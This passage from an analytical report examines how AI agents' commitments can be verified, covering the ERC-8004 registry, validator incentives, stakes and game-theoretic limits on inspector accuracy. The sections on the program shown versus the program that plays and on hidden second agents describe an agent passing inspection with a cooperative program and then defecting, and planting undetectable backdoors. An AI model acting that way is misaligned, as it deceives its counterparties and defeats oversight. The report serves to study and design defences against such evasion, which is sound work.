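A validator can rerun the job and compare the results. It puts up a *stake*, a deposit it loses if it reports dishonestly. In the discussion thread for the ERC-8004 standard, AgentChain's developers describe a related system in which the worker locks up collateral and anyone can dispute the result. The two sides split the computation into parts, find the first part on which they disagree, and repeat the process on that part. Eleven rounds are enough to narrow four billion steps down to one. A proof about that step settles the dispute, and the loser forfeits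 its collateral.

This certifies that the output follows from the program and the input. Whoever checks the result needs both, so this suits public programs. An agent with a secret policy would have to show that policy to every validator that reruns the job, which defeats the purpose of verifying without disclosure. A language model also makes random choices, so the validators would need its random numbers.

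The other two kinds can keep the policy hidden. A zero-knowledge proof would certify that a committed model produced a particular output, and an enclave's attestation would certify which code a genuine chip was running. In the first draft, the validator for both kinds is a smart contract that checks the proof. The specification also allows a "trusted judge", whose score certifies only the judge's opinion.

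All of these verdicts are about finished work. But the registry does not check what a score means, so a validator could also inspect an agent's whole package, as the auditor in a box does, and record a pass.

### A million registrations and almost no validation

The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026. By September they were running on more than twenty networks, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the registered agents on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. ASPERN, a site that tracks funds run by agents, and *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026) keep running counts. The three sources cover different networks and apply different tests, so their counts do not show a trend.

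| Count | Date (2026) | Registrations | Share that pass the test | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 13 May | 173,473 | about 7% | Valid file that lists a service |
| ASPERN | 21 October | 941,317 | 22% | Readable file |
| Lehmann | 22 November | 1,172,447 | 7.5% | Valid file at a working link |

Most registrations are placeholders. ASPERN counts 703,467 distinct owners, but one person can own many wallets, so this figure may overstate adoption. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found many wallets that had each registered a single agent, which is consistent with people registering in the hope of receiving free tokens. When ASPERN contacted 2,579 computers that were supposed to host agents, 683 answered.

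The reputation registry has more activity, but little of it is informative. Xiong and colleagues counted about 155,000 ratings, of which at least 98.7% on each network came without proof of a payment or a link to a task. On Base, one more top rating is enough to lift the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. It costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments. On Ethereum, about 95% of agents had no client feedback at all by June, according to *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*

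The validation registry is hardly in use. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment on any main network up to May, though the project's code repository, erc-8004, had earlier listed a validation contract on several test networks. Singh reports that the project then withdrew the registry to rework it with specialists in secure hardware, and that it was not among the official contracts in September. Lehmann's page still described it as "in development" in November. Developers who need validation now arrange it with individual providers, so there is no shared public record of verdicts, and only the registry's design can be assessed.

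### From finished work to conditional commitments

Suppose that two agents want to use the registry to play the Prisoner's Dilemma as Reciprocators, which cooperate if the other side passes and defect if it fails. They could proceed as follows:

1. They agree on the exact wording of the property, "plays C when its input is 'pass'", and on the validators they will accept. They use the wording's fingerprint as the tag.
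2. Each files a request containing the fingerprint of its program.
3. Once both requests are public, the validators inspect the programs and record their scores.
4. A smart contract reads both records. It treats a score of 100, from an accepted validator and under the agreed tag, as "pass", and anything else as "fail".
5. Each agent moves through the contract, with proof that the inspected program chose the move.

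The existing registry would cover steps 2 and 3. The fingerprint in a request already works as a cryptographic commitment to the program. Step 1 needs only a convention about tags. The contract in step 4 would be new, because each record describes one agent without referring to the other. The contract should read the scores once and ignore later changes, since a validator may answer the same request repeatedly and the registry shows only the latest score.

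Step 5 is the hard one, because a registered identity is not tied to any particular program. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, an AI developer objected that the language model behind an agent is not part of its identity, so the agent's behaviour can change while its entry stays the same. Singh adds that an owner can sell an identity along with its good record. Publishing a fingerprint of the agent's contents does not solve this, because, as another participant in the thread wrote, it is evidence of what went in, "not proof of what executed". The request would have to identify the program, its instructions and its model by fingerprint, and each move would need an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof that refers to the same fingerprints.

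A simpler way to use the registry is to check afterward whether an agent kept its promise. Suppose a seller's agent promises to deliver a dataset if the buyer pays, and puts a deposit into a smart contract. After the exchange, a validator checks whether the buyer paid without receiving the data. If so, the contract gives the deposit to the buyer. The registry was designed for judging finished work like this, and the validator doesn't need to see the agent's policy. But the buyer learns nothing beforehand about how the agent will behave, so the deposit has to be large enough to make breaking the promise unprofitable. The validator also has to be able to observe what happened, so a deposit can't enforce a promise to keep a secret if nobody can trace the leak.

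### Who picks the validator

Only the agent's owner or operator can file a request, and they choose the validator, as the plants in Gujarat chose their inspectors. They may well pay the validator too. An owner can also name a second wallet of their own as the validator. The registry can average an agent's scores over all its validators, so if an owner gives their own agent ten scores of 100 and an honest validator gives it a 0, the average is 91.

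Readers can protect themselves by using the registry's summary function to count only validators they trust. Two agents about to deal with each other can go further and arrange for each to be checked by a validator the other chooses. A stranger looking through thousands of agents has to rely on some list of reputable validators, which the standard does not provide.

*ERC-8294*, a draft extension, would let a network of validators answer in place of one. A client could ask for a certain number of validators from a minimum number of separate operators and receive their signed answers in a bundle. That would make bribery more expensive, but whoever assembles the bundle could leave answers out. Suppose the network picks five validators and needs only three answers. If three pass the agent and two fail it, the assembler can make the verdict look unanimous by publishing only the passes. A developer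 acknowledged this gap in the discussion of the draft.

One proposed remedy is to choose the validators with a formula based on the request's fingerprint, so that everyone can see whose answer is missing. But the owner controls the random string in the file and can change it until the formula picks friendly validators. If a fifth of a large pool is friendly, at least three of the five validators chosen will be friendly about 6% of the time, so an owner would need about 17 tries on average, and each try takes a computer a fraction of a second. The formula should therefore also use a random number that nobody knows until after the owner has filed the request.

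### What a stake covers

The standard leaves stakes and penalties to each validation service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) suggests that a validation claim can be linked to the validator's identity and stake, but the registry has no field for a stake. A reader who finds a score of 100 cannot tell from the entry whether the validator would lose anything if the score were false.

Even a large stake may not cover the harm from false passes, because a validator can use the same stake to back many verdicts at once. For example, if a validator with a $10,000 stake wrongly passes 100 agents, and each cheats a partner out of $1,000, the harm is $100,000, ten times the stake. The stake also may not reach the victims, because in AgentChain's system it goes to whoever wins the dispute.

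A validator also loses its stake only if someone shows that its verdict was false. This is easy when a contract can check a single disputed step, but a judgement like "this agent won't invent rival offers" has no such step. A false pass on a promise may come to light only when the agent breaks it, perhaps months after the dispute period has ended. If the policy is secret, outsiders have nothing to rerun in the meantime. A stake is therefore much better security for a verdict on a finished computation than for one on future conduct.

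Xiong and colleagues recommend that the cost of influencing an agent's rating should rise with the value that depends on it. For validators, this would mean locking a separate stake for each deal until the deal is complete.

### What a permanent record gives away

Nobody can delete the registry's entries, which is useful for audits but bad for secrecy. If an agent requests a check before each deal, its competitors can see when it is negotiating, and the tag may show what the deal is about.

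The scores can also reveal the secret the inspection was supposed to protect. Suppose the seller's agent has a hidden floor price of 600. In March one buyer asks whether the floor is at most 700, and the agent passes. In April another asks whether it is at most 580, and the agent fails. If the tags identify the questions, every later buyer can tell from the registry that the floor is between 581 and 700.

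Any owner, honest or not, can escape an agent's old failures by registering it again under a new number, so a clean record means little.

One clear benefit of publicity is that the people an agent works for can check whether it has obtained certificates that support collusion. But they would need the wording behind each tag, which the standard does not require anyone to publish.

Ethereum's companion draft ERC-8126 covers checks on matters such as an agent's code and wallet. Only the holder of the agent's wallet sees the detailed results, but a risk score from 0 to 100 can go into the validation registry. If two agents expect to meet only once, one agent's validator can sign its verdict and send it directly to the other agent, which can check the signature without any registry.

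## What an agent must trust about an inspector

A score of 100 in a registry is worth acting on only if several assumptions behind it are true. Some matter to the agent that relies on the verdict, and others to the agent whose program the inspector reads. When two agents have each other inspected, all of them matter to both agents.

### Seven requirements

1. *The inspected program is the one that acts.* The relying agent needs this, because a pass for an idle program protects nobody.
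2. *The certified property is the one that matters.* The relying agent needs this too, since a correct answer to the wrong question is no use to it.
3. *The inspector is competent.* Both sides need this. A false pass exposes the relying agent to a cheat, and a false fail costs an honest agent its deal.
4. *The inspector is honest, and nobody who would gain from a wrong verdict pays it.* The obvious danger is a cheat buying a pass, but a competitor could also buy a false fail.
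5. *The inspector leaks nothing and asks nothing beyond the agreed question.* Only the inspected agent needs this. The relying agent may even prefer a leaky inspector.
6. *The verdicts reach both sides unaltered and at the same time.* Both sides need this. If one verdict goes missing, its recipient will treat it as a fail and defect, while the other side cooperates and gets 0.
7. *The program does not change afterwards, and its owner does not act through another agent.* The relying agent needs this.

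Whoever chooses the inspector will tend to tolerate faults that benefit them. A plant in Gujarat had no reason to avoid a lenient auditor, and a buyer would have little reason to avoid an inspector that reveals the seller's lowest price. One way to divide control is to let the relying agent pick the inspector and the inspected agent approve the question and the limit on what the inspector can disclose.

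Duclaux and colleagues compare the second requirement to the economist Bengt Holmström's finding that an employer can use an extra signal to improve a worker's contract only if the signal carries information about the worker's conduct that the results of the work don't already provide. They also give a counting test, by which a player can have undetectable deviations only if the number of possible verdicts times the number of moves is no greater than the number of programs. With two verdicts and two moves the product is four, so the test can't rule out undetectable deviations once there are four or more programs. Whether a one-bit verdict catches every deviation then depends entirely on its wording.

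### The program shown and the program that plays

In comments printed in *Proof of Collusion*, an informal essay on how cryptography might help AI systems collude, Nisan Stiennon describes how the first requirement can fail. He imagines being an AI that writes the proof program described earlier, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other side will. He shows you the program and falsely claims that it is his source code, so you cooperate and he defects.

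Stiennon points out that proofs about a program describe only a program that the agent has. Verification also requires proof that the agent is that program. Otherwise, the agent can write a cooperative program, prove true facts about it, discard it and do as it likes.

In the four-program game, an owner could submit a Reciprocator for inspection, pass, and then run a Defector, getting a payoff of 5 against an opponent that trusts the verdict. A more accurate inspector wouldn't prevent this, because the verdict on the submitted program was correct. If every owner can do this, every player can deviate undetected, and mutual defection is the only pure equilibrium left. A cryptographic commitment to the program doesn't help either, since it binds the owner to a file without showing that the file is the one running.

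Stiennon suggests a combination of remedies, in which each answers a doubt about the one before:

- Attestation lets the relying agent check that the running code matches the fingerprint in the verdict.
- Secure boot makes a machine start only with software whose signature it has checked, so that nobody can tamper with the layers underneath the code.
- Audits of chip factories guard against chips that differ from their design.
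- Probabilistically checkable proofs, which a verifier can check by reading a few random places, could show that the design itself is sound.

The chain of trust ends with people inspecting a factory. Two agents negotiating a price will probably check only the first link and trust the chipmaker for the rest.

Attestation also does not ensure that the owner carries out the program's output. An attested program can output "cooperate" while its owner fails to deliver the goods. The stronger remedy is to make the certified program the only thing that can act, as in Tennenholtz's original model. The program can hold the bank account, or a smart contract can accept only moves that carry the right proof. The secret key that controls the account must be generated inside the enclave, because an owner who generated it herself could keep a copy.

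### Checking that nothing else is running

Handing over the action works for payments, bids and the release of a file, but not for promises to refrain, such as not attacking a weak point or not telling a competitor what the agent has learned. A certified agent can keep such a promise while a second agent acting for the same owner breaks it. The relying agent therefore needs to check both that the certified program is running and that no other program is acting for that owner.

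The negative check is much harder than the positive check, which involves only one machine. If an owner has 400 machines and hides a second agent on one of them, an inspector who checks 40 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If she chooses 40 at random again each month, her chance of having found it rises to about 72% after a year and reaches 95% after 29 visits. These figures assume that the owner doesn't move the agent to avoid her and that the list of machines is complete, but anyone can rent a server under another name. Arms control has the same difficulty, because inspectors could test every declared warhead perfectly and still learn nothing about undeclared ones.

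It is usually easier to limit what a second agent could do. The two sides can agree that only offers signed with the certified agent's key count, so a second negotiator poses no risk to the contract. For promises not to do something, a deposit like the one described for the registry can also cover breaches by anyone acting for the owner, if someone can trace the breaches to her.

An agent may also change after it is certified. Owners of agents built on language models replace the model, edit the instructions and let the agent accumulate memories of past conversations. An agent with a month of memories can behave differently from the one that passed inspection without any, even if its code is identical. Either each change requires a new inspection, or the inspector has to certify the program's rule for accepting changes, such as installing a new version only after it has passed inspection.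 A wrapper avoids much of this, because the commitment it enforces doesn't depend on the model inside.

*Proof of Collusion* warns that an agent that rewrites itself to be easier to inspect could also plant a backdoor in the new version that nobody could feasibly find. The essay tentatively proposes "homomorphic retraining", in which the other agent retrains the suspect one under encryption to remove any backdoor without exposing the suspect's design. Encrypted training of a large network is far from practical at the speeds reported earlier, and the essay concedes that its arguments are not watertight.

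### How accurate the inspector must be

The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose the inspector fails an honest program with probability a and passes a dishonest one with probability b, and that its errors are independent. Two Reciprocators meet:

- Both pass with probability (1 − a)², and each gets R.
- With probability a(1 − a), the first passes and the second fails. The first defects and gets T, and the second cooperates and gets S. The reverse is equally likely.
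- Both fail with probability a², and each gets P.

A Defector gets T if it receives a false pass and P otherwise. Two Reciprocators therefore stay in equilibrium if

(1 − a)²R + a(1 − a)(T + S) + a²P ≥ bT + (1 − b)P.

The Defector is the only dishonest program that needs checking. Defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a dishonest program that sometimes cooperates does worse than one that never does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition becomes 3 − a − a² ≥ 1 + 4b.

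| False fails (a) | Average payoff of two Reciprocators | Highest tolerable rate of false passes (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.89 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 1.56 | 0.14 |

These limits are loose because the temptation payoff T is only 5. With no false fails, the false-pass rate b can be at most (R − P)/(T − P). If T were 201, that limit would fall from 50% to 1%, so an inspector accurate enough for small purchases may be too unreliable for a large one.

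False fails have the useful side effect of stopping the drift towards unconditional cooperation described earlier. When an opponent fails by mistake, a Reciprocator defects and so earns more than a Cooperator would. Against a Reciprocator at a = 0.1, another Reciprocator earns 2.89 and a Cooperator earns 2.70.

The formula leaves out several things that make an inspector's job harder:

- *Shared errors.* If two agents run the same honest program and the inspector misreads both or neither, they average 3 − 2a. At a = 0.1 the limit on b falls to 0.45.
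- *Repeated attempts.* If a cheat can resubmit until it passes, a false-pass rate of 10% becomes 52% after seven tries. The inspector has to limit attempts, charge for them or put them on record.
- *Knowing one's own verdict.* The formula assumes that an honest agent cooperates with a passing opponent even after failing inspection itself, when it can expect to get 0. If the agreed property asks for cooperation only when both pass, an honest agent avoids that loss, but two Reciprocators average only 2.62 at a = 0.1. A Defector then needs its honest opponent to pass as well, so it averages 1 + 3.6b, and b can be at most 0.45. It is better to send each verdict only to the other side.
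- *Cheats already in the population.* A falsely passed Defector rewards itself and also pulls its honest opponent down from 1 to 0. If a share h of agents are Reciprocators and the rest Defectors, with no false fails, Reciprocators earn more only if h is above b/(2 − 3b). That is about 9% at b = 0.14, roughly the rate at which Gujarat's reformed auditors passed bad readings, and 50% at b = 0.4.

With the same payoffs, a guaranteed false pass raises an owner's payoff from 3 to 5, so she would pay a corrupt inspector up to T − R = 2 for it. If she has only a Defector to submit, it raises her payoff from 1 to 5, so she would pay up to 4. An inspector must stand to lose more than that for each verdict it sells.

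A bond posted by the agent's owner must likewise exceed 2 if a false pass is certain and cheating always comes to light. If cheating comes to light only a quarter of the time, the bond must exceed 8. Even a poor inspection reduces the bond needed. At a false-pass rate of 65%, about the rate for auditors in Gujarat who were paid by the plants they audited, a Defector averages 3.6. A bond of just over 0.9 then makes cheating unprofitable if it always comes to light.

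### When a "fail" might be a mistake

The calculation so far leaves out an agent's doubt about whether a "fail" is the inspector's error. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that such doubt can destroy the value of a commitment, however small the chance of error. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example with the following payoffs, the leader's listed first.

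| | Follower plays X | Follower plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays X** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays Y** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader does better with Y whatever the follower plays, and the follower does best by copying the leader. If they move at the same time, both play Y and get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the leader plays X and the follower copies it. The leader then gets 5, so it gains from being committed to X.

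Now suppose the follower sees the leader's move through a signal that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is sure the leader plays X, it should treat a "Y" signal as an error and play X anyway. But if the follower ignores the signal, the leader can play Y and get 6. So the leader can't always play X in equilibrium, and the only equilibrium without randomisation has both playing Y.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. When the noise is small, there is always a mixed equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. With 1% noise, the leader plays X 99% of the time. The follower always copies an "X" signal and plays X after 49% of "Y" signals. A "Y" signal is then equally likely to be an error by the signal or a real deviation by the leader, so the follower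 doesn't mind which move it makes. The leader averages 4.99, almost the full value of the commitment. Turocy's calculations show that an equilibrium of this kind survives as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time.

In a third equilibrium, the leader almost never plays X, so theory alone doesn't settle what players would do. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had 120 economics students play a similar game for five rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each group made the committed move.

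| Wrong signals | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

Noise discouraged commitment at first, as Bagwell's result would suggest, but with experience most leaders committed anyway. Huck and Müller suspected that the group without noise had become bored. By contrast, Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*, analysed the game under many evolutionary and learning processes and found that almost all allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that at least one of the outcomes under perfect observation approximately survives small noise, unless the payoffs coincide in special ways.

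Bagwell's problem doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is always the better move, so a Reciprocator gains by acting on a "fail" even if it believes the verdict is mistaken. The problem returns if reading the verdict costs something. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small cost of observing the leader's move makes the payoffs the same as if nobody could observe it, although the commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. The same applies to a perfect inspector that charges a fee per verdict. An agent that is sure of meeting Reciprocators earns 3 by skipping the verdict and always cooperating, and less than 3 if it pays for the verdict. But if everyone skips the verdict, Defectors do well. The verdict should therefore be free to read. The inspected agents could pay instead, preferably through a flat contribution to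 a central fund, as in the Gujarat reform, so that they don't become the inspector's customers.

Weak information is more useful when agents meet repeatedly. In *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, Block and Levine (2015) study players who have some chance of directly understanding an opponent's intentions, and prove that even weak information of this kind supports a wide range of outcomes. Block, in work that covers games played through computer programs, considers games where only some players receive informative signals. If they can exchange public messages, there is an equilibrium in which they truthfully share what they know. That would help where an inspector's verdict reaches only one side.

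### When punishing costs the punisher

In some conflicts, mutual defection is the worst outcome for everyone. Suppose it gives each player 0 and cooperating against a defector gives 1, with the other payoffs still 5 and 3. A Reciprocator that meets a failed Defector now gets 0 for punishing it, but would get 1 for cooperating.

Both a Reciprocator and a Cooperator pass an inspection that checks only for cooperation on "pass". They earn the same against honest opponents, but the Cooperator earns more against Defectors. Owners will therefore gradually switch to Cooperators, and Defectors will earn 5 against them. DiGiovanni and Clifton's war example has the same weakness, since country 2 must fight a damaging war to carry out its threat to reject every offer from a country without the right device.

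The inspector can prevent this by certifying the response to "fail" as well, so that a program passes only if it cooperates on "pass" and defects on "fail". A Cooperator then fails, Reciprocators defect against it, and it gets 1 instead of 3. However, a pass now reveals that the agent will punish, whereas an agent that would never retaliate could pass under the narrower property. Mistakes also do more harm, because two honest agents that both fail by error end up in the worst outcome.

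### The cases compared

The table rates each arrangement against the seven requirements. "Yes" means the mechanism itself secures the requirement, "part" that it does so only in some cases, "trust" that the requirement depends on trusting a person, firm or chip, and "no" that nothing secures it. A dash means the requirement doesn't apply. The ratings are original to this report. No arrangement gets a "yes" in the last column.

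| | Same program acts | Right property | Accurate | Independent | Keeps secrets | Verdict intact | No change or second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goethe's note, held by Böttiger | trust | yes | yes | no | trust, broken | trust | – |
| Warheads compared with bubble detectors | yes | trust | part | yes | part | yes | no |
| Auditors paid by the plant | yes | yes | no | no | – | yes | no |
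| Randomly assigned auditors with back-checks | yes | yes | part | yes | – | yes | part |
| Copies of both agents in a sealed box | no | yes | yes | yes | trust | trust | no |
| Checker run on encrypted code | no | yes | part | yes | part | yes | no |
| Zero-knowledge proofs about a hidden rule | yes | part | yes | yes | yes | yes | part |
| Zero-knowledge proofs about a neural network | yes | part | yes | yes | yes | yes | part |
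| Language model in an enclave | part | yes | part | yes | trust | trust | no |
| Negotiation inside an enclave | trust | part | part | yes | trust | trust | part |
| Public registry of verdicts | no | no | trust | no | no | yes | no |
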